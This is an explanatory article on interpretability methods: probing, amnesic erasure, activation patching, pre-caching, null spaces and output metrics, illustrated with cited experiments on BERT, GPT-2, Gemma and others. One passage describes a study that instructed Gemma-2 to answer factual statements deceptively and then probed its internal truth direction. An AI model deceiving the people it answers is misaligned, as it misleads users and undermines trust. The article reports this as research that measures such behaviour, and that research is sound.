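# What it means for a neural network to use information: relative to which output and which inputs

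## What is claimed when a network is said to use information?

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights that turns an input into an output through a series of steps called layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list the previous layer produced. These intermediate lists are the network's internal states, also called activations or representations. Interpretability is the study of what these states contain and do, and one of its most common claims is that a network "uses" some piece of information. For example, a paper might claim that a language model uses a word's part of speech to predict the word, or uses the truth of a statement when it answers a question about it.

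Most recent work on such claims concerns transformer language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes one internal state for each token position. The smaller version of BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, has twelve layers, and the state at each position is a vector of 768 numbers. A final step turns a state into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers specify a place in the model, called a site, by naming a layer, a token position, and often a single component or a direction within the vector. They can record the state at any site exactly and can overwrite it, but they have no key to what the numbers mean.

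### Probes

Researchers usually find out what a state contains by training a second, much smaller model, called a probe, on it. They run the network on many labelled inputs, such as thousands of words tagged by part of speech, record the state h at one site for each word, and train the probe to predict the tag from h. A linear probe computes g(Wh + b), where W and b are learned weights and g turns the raw result into a prediction. If the probe does well on inputs it was not trained on, the property is decodable at that site.

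A network may not use information that a probe can decode from it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give several reasons. The probe may have picked up something correlated with the property, as word frequency is correlated with part of speech. A very flexible probe may fit noise. Or the property may be present, but later layers never use it. Researchers can guard against fitting noise by keeping probes simple and checking how well the same probe learns randomly assigned labels. Better probing can't reveal whether later layers use the property, because a probe's accuracy depends only on the labels and the network's state at the probed site.

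*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) gives a medical example from Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight language model. A linear probe at layer 23 separated hazardous from benign clinical cases with an AUROC of 98.2% (the chance that a random hazardous case gets a higher probe score than a random benign one). The model's written answers detected 45.1% of the hazards. The paper calls this a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does. That subtraction is loose, since a ranking score and a detection rate are different quantities. The probe also had the advantage of training on labelled hazards. Still, the model's answers often missed hazards that a simple classifier could detect from layer 23.

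### The adding network

In a large model one can always suspect that the probe was at fault. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, removed that doubt by writing down a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three whole numbers from 0 to 9, (i, j, k), and outputs their sum. Between input and output sit three units, here labelled A, B and C:

- A = i + j
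- B = i + j + k
- C = k
- output = 0·A + 1·B + 0·C

For the input (1, 2, 3), A holds 3, B holds 6, C holds 3, and the output is 6. A probe on A recovers i + j perfectly because A's value is i + j, and a probe on C recovers k for the same reason. But A and C have output weights of zero, so the output is still 6 if A is set to 9 or any other value.

From the probing results alone, one might well conclude that the network adds i and j first and then adds k. An intervention can test this by changing an internal state while the network runs and letting the rest of the computation proceed from the changed state. Geiger and colleagues use an interchange intervention, now better known as activation patching, which takes the new state from a run on a different input. Suppose we run the network on (4, 5, 6) and copy the state that supposedly carries i + j, which is 9. We then run it on (1, 2, 3) and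 replace the same state with the copy. If the network really added this intermediate sum to k, it would now output 9 + 3 = 12. The hand-built network still outputs 6. If we patch B instead, it outputs 15, the total for (4, 5, 6).

Changing i or j in the input changes the output through B, so this network does not ignore i + j altogether. However, the copy of i + j held in A has no effect on the output. The claim "the network uses i + j" is therefore definite only when we specify the site.

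### Amnesic probing

In a trained language model, information about a word's part of speech is spread over many of the numbers in a state vector, mixed with everything else the vector encodes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed erasing the property from the whole vector and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. Erasure here means an intervention meant to remove the information about one property and leave the rest of the state unchanged.

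1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the state h.
2. Project the probe's direction away. For a two-class property the probe's weights form a single direction w, and the new state is h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w. Nothing of h′ lies along w, so this probe now gives the same output for every input.
3. Train a fresh probe on h′, project its direction away too, and continue until a new probe does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the commonest class.
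4. Let the model finish its computation from the projected states, and measure how well it performs.
5. Do the same with an equal number of randomly chosen directions removed. Any large cut does some damage, and only damage beyond this control counts as evidence about the property.

As a further check, they restored the property by attaching a code for the correct label to each projected state. They then retrained the next layer and tested whether performance recovered.

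Step 3 must be repeated because removing one direction can leave the information in place. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates this with a state of two coordinates that both hold the same binary value, h = (y, y). Suppose the probe relies on the first coordinate. Projecting that coordinate away leaves (0, y), from which a new probe recovers y perfectly. If the later computation depends on the first coordinate, performance collapses although the information is still present. If it depends on the second, performance does not change, although the network still needs y. Jiang found the same in small sequence models trained on tasks such as tracking bracket depth. After one direction was removed, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs, yet on the bracket task the removal reduced task accuracy by close to a third. A researcher who stopped there would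 have attributed that drop to the loss of information that was still present.

Elazar and colleagues applied the full procedure to the last layer of BERT. BERT had to predict the word at each position, with the word itself visible in the input, and it got about 94% right before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Always guessing the commonest class (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
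|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 59.25 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 58.51 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 |
| Named-entity type | 93.53 | 86.09 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34 | 31.76 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.00 | 11.44 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |

Phrase boundaries were plainly decodable, but removing them did not reduce word accuracy, which rose slightly from 94.00%. Gains on some words were not hiding losses on others, because the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between BERT's predictions before and after was only 0.01, the same as when random directions were removed. Removing coarse part of speech (twelve classes such as noun, verb and determiner) lowered word accuracy by 32 points, against fewer than 5 for the random control. The dependency row is much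 harder to interpret because removing 738 of 768 directions leaves little of the state to compare.

The phrase-boundary result is narrower than "BERT does not use phrase boundaries", because the word was present in the input and by the last layer the model mostly has to reproduce it. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process boundaries at an earlier stage, and their experiments with hidden words and with earlier layers gave partly different results. They also state limits on the method, which removes only what a linear classifier can find. The classifiers may rely on any feature that correlates with the label, so what is removed only approximates the abstract property. It is also unclear whether a network has a representation of part of speech that could be removed without affecting anything else. And because the number of removed directions differs so much between properties, the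 size of the drop does not rank them by importance.

Later work supports the worry about collateral damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the part-of-speech and dependency experiments with two erasers that remove fewer directions. Mean projection removes, for each class, the direction from the average state of all other words to the average state of that class. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. For coarse part of speech, each method needed 12 directions, while the original method needed 240 in their rerun. Word accuracy fell by about 21 points with the original method, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. Removing 12 random directions lowered it by less than half a point. This suggests that BERT's last step does use part of speech, but most of the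 original 32-point loss probably came from other information removed along with it.

They did not retest phrase boundaries because they lacked the data. An eraser that removes too much cannot explain the lack of an effect, so this criticism does not apply to that result. But the eraser may have removed too little, leaving the boundaries encoded in some nonlinear form.

### A truth probe in Gemma 2

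The same separation appears in language models newer and larger than BERT. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model that Google released in 2024. They gave it factual statements on topics such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, instructed it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". A known probe direction at layer 20 distinguished true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

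Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break the probe's direction into parts, rather than removing it whole. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained model that approximates each internal state as a weighted sum of directions from a fixed dictionary, with only a few active at once. The dictionary here had 16,384 entries, called features. They ranked the features by how closely each lines up with the probe's direction, and again by how strongly a small change in each would shift the logit difference, here the score for "True" minus the score for "False". The two top-16 lists shared two features, and the two top-200 lists shared 22.

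They then subtracted chosen features from the state and let the model answer. Removing 16 features that ranked high on longer versions of both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. By contrast, the probe's reading shifted far more when they removed the probe-only features than when they removed the shared ones.

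Projecting out the truth probe's whole direction flipped 18% of answers, so the direction does affect behaviour. But the features that line up best with the probe differ from the set that carries most of that effect. The contrast is smaller on fresh data. When the rankings were computed on one half of the statements and the flips counted on the other, the figures were 12% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. Features that ranked at the top only for their influence on the True/False score flipped just 5% or so, which counts against the objection that features chosen for that influence were bound to affect the score. All these results come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

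*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper split in a smaller Gemma 2 with a probe for toxic content. Removing the features that contributed to the probe's score but not to the next token cut the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and left the most likely next token unchanged on every prompt. The score did not fall to zero, so some of the information presumably remained. Removing the features that contributed only to the next token changed that token every time and left the score almost unchanged. The split was less clean for a truthfulness probe, with a quarter of the next tokens changing.

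An intervention may fail to change the output because it was the wrong intervention, even if the network uses the information. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small maze drawn in text. From the states at the end of its reasoning, they could decode quite well how settled the next move was. Pushing those states along a direction for a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, exactly as often as a random push of equal size. But copying in the entire state of the last twelve reasoning tokens from another run redirected the move in 20.8% of cases. Okcu and colleagues rightly do not conclude that the model leaves the information unused. Their probe measured how firmly the model had settled on a move, whereas the edits tried to change which move it had settled on. More generally, Barez and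 colleagues caution that a network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same output by another route.

### What the tests measure

All these experiments compare a normal run of the network with a run in which somebody has altered one internal state. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey that bases interpretability on the theory of causation, express the comparison as an indirect effect: the value of some number m computed from the output when the state takes its natural value, minus the value of m when the researcher sets the state to something else. Averaged over inputs, and with room for ways of comparing outputs other than subtraction, the quantity is

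**Effect = average over inputs x from D of d( f(x), f(x with h replaced by a(h)) )**

Here h is the state at the chosen site, and a is the rule that supplies its replacement. In activation patching, the rule also uses a second input. The output f is the part of the network's behaviour being measured, and the metric d turns the two outputs into a number. Some metrics, such as accuracy, also need the correct answer. D is the test distribution, meaning the inputs and how often each occurs. The claim that a network uses the information means that the average of d over D is large enough to matter.

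| Choice | Adding network | BERT and part of speech | Gemma 2 and truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site h | unit A | last-layer state at the word | layer-20 state at the end of the prompt |
| Replacement a(h) | A's value on another input | h without the probes' directions | h without the chosen features |
| Output f | the sum | the predicted word | "True" or "False" |
| Metric d | difference between the sums | loss of accuracy, or KL divergence | share of answers flipped |
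| Inputs D | triples of digits | sentences from an annotated English corpus | factual statements, with an instruction to deceive |
| Effect that counts | anything above zero | more than random directions cause | more than random features cause |

The researcher chooses what goes in each of these rows, and changing one of them can be enough to change the answer. Moving the site from A to B changes the result from no effect to a complete effect. In the same BERT, using a different eraser reduced the effect of part of speech from 21 points to 4.

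The last row tends to get the least discussion. In the adding network, any nonzero effect counts as use, because the arithmetic is exact and an unused unit has an effect of exactly zero. In trained networks, almost any change to a state moves the output a little, so researchers compare against random changes of the same size. Some cases remain unclear even then. Gemma's probe-only features flipped six times as many answers as random features did, and about half as many as the shared features. Tiwari and colleagues treat the probe-only features mainly as readouts with weak effects on behaviour, but if beating the random control were the only test, the model would count as using them.

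The sections that follow take up the other choices in turn, beginning with the output.

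## Which output does the information have to affect?

In the adding network, unit A holds i + j but has no effect on the only output. Suppose we attach a second output that reads only A:

- output 1 = 0·A + 1·B + 0·C
- output 2 = 1·A + 0·B + 0·C

For the input (1, 2, 3), the outputs are 6 and 3. Patching A with 9 still leaves output 1 at 6 but changes output 2 from 3 to 9. The unit, its contents and the intervention are the same in both cases, but the network needs A only for output 2. It doesn't use C for either output.

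The second output is obvious in a network this small, but an output is easier to overlook in a language model, where one internal state contributes to many outputs and researchers often record only one of them.

### The next token and the tokens after it

A language model predicts the next token at every position in a text. The layers above the state at position i transform it into a prediction of token i + 1. Components called attention heads also carry information from earlier positions to later ones, so the same state can affect the prediction of every later token. A test that measures only the prediction of token i + 1 will miss information that affects only later predictions.

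Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, set out two hypotheses for why a model's computation at one position helps it predict later tokens. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the model computes some features because they will help later, even if they are irrelevant to the next token. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that help most with the next token also happen to help later. A test that measures only the effect on the next token would usually detect breadcrumbs, but it could miss pre-cached information.

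To separate the two, Wu and colleagues changed how the model is trained. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of prediction error summed over all positions. The loss at position j depends on the computation at j and, through attention, on the computation at every earlier position. Part of the training signal therefore adjusts the computation at an earlier position i to reduce errors at j. Myopic training removes this part of the signal. Later positions can still read the earlier states, but training no longer shapes those states for later use. The difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, called the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching reduces the loss.

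They first tried this on a task built to need pre-caching. At each step n a small two-layer transformer receives a random number xₙ and a coin flip zₙ, which is 1 with probability p. It has to output

**yₙ = zₙ · [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) · xₙ**

The value sin(10xₙ) does not affect yₙ. It affects a later output only if the coin comes up 1 at one of the next ten steps. Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small network, but computing one per step and storing it is easy. The ordinary network learned to compute one per step, since a linear probe could recover sin(10xₙ) from the first layer's state at step n. The probe could not have computed the sine itself, because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) have almost no linear relation.

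With p = 0.3, the ordinary network's loss (divided by p) was 0.003 and the myopic network's was 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Even with p = 0.01, when about nine in ten of the stored sines are never needed, the ordinary network's loss was 0.096 and the myopic network's was 1.10. An experimenter who erased sin(10xₙ) and looked only at yₙ should find no effect, even though the ordinary network needs these stored values to do the task.

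Ordinary text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28, the myopic one 3.40, and a version that could not read earlier positions 5.33. Reading earlier states therefore lowered the loss by almost two, even when training had not shaped those states for later use, and shaping them lowered it by only another 0.12. In another run, they trained a second model only to predict the next token, using past states from the ordinary model. It reached 3.26, so preparing for later positions made the ordinary model only slightly worse at predicting the next token.

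This favours the breadcrumbs explanation for small models. Wu and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes up to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap grew with size. But they fine-tuned these models from ordinary pretrained weights, so part of the gap may reflect the difficulty of retraining a model that already pre-caches.

They also found signs of pre-caching in multiplication problems padded with extra zeros. The ordinary model did better with more padding and the myopic model did worse. At a padding position the next token is just another zero, so any useful computation there helps only later outputs.

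Under both hypotheses, later predictions use the earlier state. The hypotheses differ on why that state contains the information, and the reason affects how much of the information we can expect a next-token test to find.

### Features that seem useless for the next token

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, took the question down to single features. They call a feature useless at some position if an optimal predictor of the next token could do without it. They then split the training signal that could produce a feature at position i into three parts, which add up exactly to the whole:

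- **Direct:** the signal from the next token's loss that passes through the state at i.
- **Pre-cached:** the signal from later tokens' losses that passes through the state at i.
- **Shared:** all signal that does not pass through that state. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature learned because it helps at one position can turn up at others where it doesn't.

For small models, they could measure how much each part of the signal contributed to a feature. They trained a model, found the feature's direction with a probe, then repeated the training run with the same starting weights and data. At every step of the repeat run, they calculated how far each part moved the feature towards its final form.

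One of these models learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Probes can read the state of the board from such models, including squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. Rofin and colleagues counted an occupied square as useful if flipping its disc would change the set of legal moves. The direct contribution was positive for useful squares (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 12.4) and indistinguishable from zero for useless ones (−4.7 to 2.7). The pre-cached (0.6 to 3.1) and shared (2.9 to 9.9) contributions were both positive for useless squares. Probes read the useless squares less accurately than the useful ones, as expected if useless squares lack one source of training signal.

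In a tiny model trained on children's stories, myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 but left parts of speech and grammatical dependencies about as decodable as before. This increase in loss is much larger than the one in GPT-2, although the model is far smaller, so size can't be the only thing that determines how much pre-caching matters. Differences in data and length of training may explain some of the discrepancy.

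Retraining a large model for every such measurement would cost too much. For Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues used interventions on the finished model instead. They took features from a sparse autoencoder at layer 15, set each to zero at a token where it was highly active, and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the feature at each of the following positions. For a feature with direction w they define

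**Q(w) = total KL divergence at later tokens / KL divergence at the next token**

The next token's share of the total effect is then 1/(1 + Q). With Q = 9, for example, a next-token test would capture a tenth of the measured effect. Dropping features that hardly affected any token left 14,565 of the original 16,384. Features with very high or very low Q more often concerned code, mathematics or the formal structure of text. Adding high-Q features to the model's states also made it write more code and punctuation.

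They then tested whether high-Q features account for look-ahead, meaning that future tokens can be decoded from a single state. They trained a linear map to predict, from one state, tokens up to five places beyond the next one, and measured how closely each feature aligned with the map's main directions. If look-ahead came from pre-caching, features with high Q should align most closely, but the correlation between Q and alignment was negative at every distance. Features that carry decodable information about future tokens tend to act mostly on the next token, as the breadcrumbs hypothesis predicts.

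Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The evidence is strong for this kind of look-ahead, but the linear map is itself a probe, so it finds future tokens that are linearly decodable, not necessarily those the model relies on. Rofin and colleagues also measured Q at only one layer of a fairly small model, and Q estimates the balance of training signals only near the final weights. Even with a negative correlation across thousands of features, many individual features could be pre-cached. Whatever its origin, a high-Q feature mainly affects later tokens.

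Information about a later word can also affect the next token. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right article depends on the noun that follows it. At the word "is", they found active features for "accountant". Setting features like these to zero made "an" less likely in cases the model had got right, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely in cases the model had got wrong. When the right article was "a", the more common one, the same interventions had almost no effect. An experimenter who measured only the article would therefore find that the model uses information about the coming noun when the right article is "an" but not when it is "a".

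### Output layers trained afterwards

All the outputs considered so far exist before the test. But researchers can also train a new output layer on an existing network and find that it uses information the old output layer didn't seem to use.

The best-known examples involve spurious correlations, in which a feature predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained an image classifier on this dataset with standard training. They then froze the earlier layers and trained a new last layer on a smaller set with equal numbers of all four combinations of bird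 and background.

Accuracy on the worst-handled combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. The same procedure raised it from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, of which only 1% show blond men. The rest of the network had not changed, so it must already have contained the information that the new layer used.

The new last layer is in effect a linear probe, so its success shows only that the bird type is decodable, not that the original network used it. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no improvement when the retraining data had the same imbalance as the original training data, so the new layer's advantage comes largely from the balanced examples.

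In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues tested the original network, with its last layer unchanged, on birds against a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 73.8% on the normal test images. For a classifier trained without any mismatched birds, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. They also found that the score for each class was roughly the sum of a score from the bird and a score from the background. The original classifier used the bird, but the background often outweighed it when the two conflicted. In those cases the bird may change the scores without changing the answer, and whether that counts as using the bird depends on the metric, as it does for neurons that change only a model's confidence.

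The answer is less clear for their Dominoes images, in which the top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1 and the bottom half shows something harder to classify. When the two halves agreed on every training image, the network got 0% on the worst group of mismatched test images. A new linear classifier could still decode the bottom half well when that half showed digits or clothing, but much less well when it showed cars and trucks. The top half therefore determined the network's predictions on those mismatched images, but the bottom half may still have affected the scores. Blacking out the top half doesn't settle whether it did. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that the network may treat an empty patch as evidence for a 1, which has fewer white pixels than a 0.

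Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, study a network that processes flashes of light recorded by IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. An output module, or head, takes only one state of 256 numbers as input and estimates the direction a particle came from. In that state they found a feature that is active for bright events with little noise. Removing it changed the error in the estimated direction by 0.03°, about the same as removing an unrelated feature. Replacing the whole state with an average changed the estimate by 56°.

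They then froze the network and trained a second head to predict how large the direction error would be. Removing the same feature multiplied one plus the predicted error, in degrees, by about 1.36. The trained model behaves like the two-output adding network. Before they added the second head, the feature at that site was idle for the network's only output. It was probably useful earlier in training, when the network learned to predict the total amount of light from the same state through a head that had since been removed.

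A tiny change to a network's output layer can make the output depend on information that it didn't depend on before. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* that two networks with identical outputs but different internal states can give different outputs after one training step on their last layers. This happens because the step changes the output weights by a multiple of the internal state, including the parts that had no effect on the output under the old weights.

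In the original adding network, the state for (1, 2, 3) is (3, 6, 3) and the output weights are (0, 1, 0). Suppose we now want the output to be 5 instead of 6. With a squared-error loss of ½(output − target)² and a step size of 0.01, the new weights are

(0, 1, 0) − 0.01 × (6 − 5) × (3, 6, 3) = (−0.03, 0.94, −0.03)

The weight on A is no longer zero, and patching A from 3 to 9 now lowers the output by 0.18. The original network still does not use i + j at A, but this holds only for the original output weights, because the retrained network is a different function.

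### The behavioural null space

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, define a set that makes this dependence explicit. Let ψ be any function that takes the internal state h as its input, such as the next layer or the whole of the remaining network, and let X be a set of states. The behavioural null space of ψ on X is the set of changes v that make no difference to ψ for any of those states:

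**N(ψ, X) = { v : ψ(h + v) = ψ(h) for every h in X }**

If every difference that a piece of information makes to the state belongs to this set, the information is idle for ψ.

To see how the choice of ψ matters, we can put an extra layer between the adding network's units and its two outputs. The layer computes P = A + C, R = B and S = A. Output 1 reads only R, and output 2 reads only S.

| What ψ includes | Is a change to A alone idle? | Is a change to C alone idle? |
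|---|---|---|
| The extra layer (P, R and S) | no | no |
| Everything up to output 1 | yes | yes |
| Everything up to both outputs | no | yes |

Extending ψ from the next layer to a final output can enlarge the null space but never shrink it. If a change leaves the whole of the next layer's result the same, everything computed from that result also stays the same. A change that alters the next layer's result may still have no effect on the final output, as with a change to C here. Adding another output can shrink the null space or leave it as it was, because a change must then leave both outputs the same. So in a language model, the null space for the next token alone is at least as large as the null space for all later tokens together.

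ψ can also be smaller than a layer. If a unit adds two numbers, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 changes both terms but not their sum. Grant and colleagues point out that such a change is harmless to a claim about the sum but could be harmful to a claim about the individual terms. If ψ is a single multiplication by a nonzero weight, every change to the number being multiplied changes ψ's output.

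In a transformer, each component adds its result to a running state, so information that doesn't affect one component can still reach later ones. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) examined directions in this state that have almost no effect on the final conversion into word scores in LLaMa 2, a family of models from Meta. Some components have weights suited to writing mostly into these "dark" directions, and others can read from them. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) describes one known role for these directions. The first token's state lies almost entirely in them, so attention heads can attend to that token without distorting the word scores. Information in the dark directions is nearly idle if ψ is only the final conversion, but it need not be if ψ includes the earlier attention heads.

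### Is it enough for a later component to read the information?

Researchers who study the parts of a network have reason to say that information is used as soon as a later component reads it. The claim that an attention head looks up the subject of a sentence is about what the head computes from its inputs. The final output may not show this reliably, because later components can compensate for an ablation and some changes affect the output only in certain contexts. On this view, ψ should be the component in question.

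Others hold that only an effect on behaviour counts. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, apply that standard to rhyming couplets. They gave models a first line ending in a word such as "fright" and studied the line break after it, before the second line begins. In the largest models they tested from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme well. They then patched in the line-break state from a prompt with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching at the best layer produced the other rhyme in 63% of completions (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it almost never did, although patching the state at the rhyme word worked well.

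The line break is the same token in every prompt, so information about the rhyme can only have reached it through attention heads that read earlier positions. Those heads used the information in all three models by the first standard, but only Gemma meets the second, because the copy at the line break doesn't affect the rhyme in the other two. Ma and Rui therefore call a site "planning-compatible" if the rhyme is especially decodable there, and "causally active" only if patching there changes the rhyme.

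The first standard is too weak for a claim about the network as a whole. In the table's network, P reads C, but neither output reads P, so it would be odd to say that the network uses C. Requiring a chain of components from the information to an output, each reading the one before, would exclude this case but still not guarantee that the information affects the output. Suppose one unit computes A, another computes −A, and the output is B plus both of them. Both units read A, and changing either unit alone changes the output, but changing A has no effect because the two contributions cancel. We therefore need A to explain either unit's value, but not to predict the output.

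The second standard does not count such cases as use, but a negative result depends on which behaviour was measured. Ma and Rui scored the rhyme, so the state at the line break in Qwen or Llama might still affect other words in the second line. One changed output is enough to show use by this standard, but an unchanged rhyme shows only that the patched information did not affect the rhyme.

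## Which measure of the output decides the answer?

After choosing an output, researchers still need a rule for measuring how much it changes. For example, if the bird in a Waterbirds image affects the class scores but not the predicted class, the network counts as using the bird under a rule that measures changes in the scores, but not under one that only checks whether the prediction changes.

### Six metrics

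The last step of a language model converts the logit zᵢ of each token i to a probability:

**pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)**

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit is meaningful only relative to other logits. In the table below, r is the right answer, w is a wrong answer that the researcher picks for comparison, and q is the probability distribution after the intervention.

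| Metric | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of inputs on which r has the highest logit | any change that leaves the top answer the same |
| Answer rank | number of tokens with a higher logit than r | any change that does not move r past another token |
| Probability | pᵣ | most changes when pᵣ is near 0 or 1 |
| Log-probability | log pᵣ | most changes when pᵣ is near 1 |
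| Logit difference | zᵣ − z_w, which equals log pᵣ − log p_w | changes that move r and w equally, and changes to all other tokens |
| KL divergence | sum over all tokens of pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ) | whether the change helped or hurt the right answer |

The loss that language models train on is the average of −log pᵣ, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses as log-probability.

Suppose an intervention adds 2 to the right answer's logit and leaves the other logits unchanged. This multiplies the odds of the right answer by e², or about 7.4, but the metrics show very different effects depending on the model's original logits.

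| Probability before | Strongest rival before | Probability after | Change in log-probability | Change in logit difference | KL divergence | New top answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.07 | +1.94 | +2 | 0.04 | no |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.76 | +0.93 | +2 | 0.47 | yes |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.88 | +0.57 | +2 | 0.43 | no |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.999 | +0.01 | +2 | 0.01 | no |

The gain in probability ranges from 1 to 46 percentage points, and accuracy changes in only one of the four cases. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn that probability exaggerates effects near the threshold between two answers and understates effects elsewhere. They also warn that accuracy and rank don't change until a threshold is crossed, so using them attributes the whole effect to whichever component happens to cross it.

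Accuracy can even make every part of a mechanism look unused. Suppose three components each add 1 to a logit difference that would be −1.5 without them. The full model has a logit difference of 1.5 and answers correctly. Removing any one component lowers the difference to 0.5, so the answer stays correct and accuracy doesn't change, but removing all three makes the answer wrong.

KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, which is useful when nobody knows in advance which tokens will change. But it also picks up variation unrelated to the task, and it measures only distance from a reference distribution. *What Drives Representation Steering?* points out that a patch can move the output away from the reference without moving it towards the other answer. This 2026 study therefore tried a directional version, which takes the output's distance from each of two runs' outputs and subtracts one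 from the other. In the study's experiments on steering a model's refusals, this version gave much the same results as the logit difference.

Metrics often agree. *Weight Patching* (2026) looked for the components that control how a model follows instructions, once by measuring KL divergence and once by comparing an internal state with a target vector. The two searches found nearly the same attention heads and neurons.

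### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

The measures agreed less well when *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) examined where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. Meng and colleagues had proposed in 2022 that such models retrieve a fact mainly at the last token of its subject, such as the end of "The Eiffel Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in".

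Zhang and Nanda ran the model on a corrupted prompt, copied in activations from the clean prompt and measured how far this restored the right answer. They corrupted the prompt either by swapping the subject for a similar one, such as "The Colosseum", or by adding random noise to the subject's initial representation. They patched the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each token position separately, five adjacent layers at a time. For each metric, they added up the effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

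| Corruption | Last ÷ middle, by probability | Last ÷ middle, by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With a swapped subject, both metrics rank the last token first, but its lead is large by probability and small by logit difference. With noise, the metrics give opposite orders, and the last token matters more by probability but less by logit difference. Both metrics use the same patched activations in each row, so the disagreement comes only from the choice of metric.

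Zhang and Nanda do not explain this gap. One plausible cause is the nonlinearity in the worked example, since a patch adds much more probability to the right answer when it brings that answer close to the top than when the answer starts further down. The middle tokens have some effect under both metrics, so switching metrics does not change whether they count as used. The experiment does weaken any claim, based on probability alone, that the model recalls the fact at the last token.

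### Components that lower the right answer

A component can also go unnoticed altogether if we measure only probability. The best-known example is from a task called indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should answer "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues identified a set of attention heads that perform the task, and two heads, 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) and 11.10 (layer 11, head 10), that work against it by lowering the logit of the right name.

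Zhang and Nanda tried to find these heads again by patching. They corrupted the prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They then copied in one head at a time from the clean run. In the corrupted run the average probability of "Mary" is only 0.03. A head that works against "Mary" can lower this average by at most 0.03, because a probability cannot fall below zero.

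A head counted as detected if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. The average was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, so the lower cutoff was −0.027. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022 and was not detected. To reach the cutoff, it would have had to lower the probability almost to zero. Both heads were detected by logit difference, which has no lower limit. Both were also detected by probability when the corruption was random noise, which left "Mary" with an average probability of 0.13 and so more room to fall.

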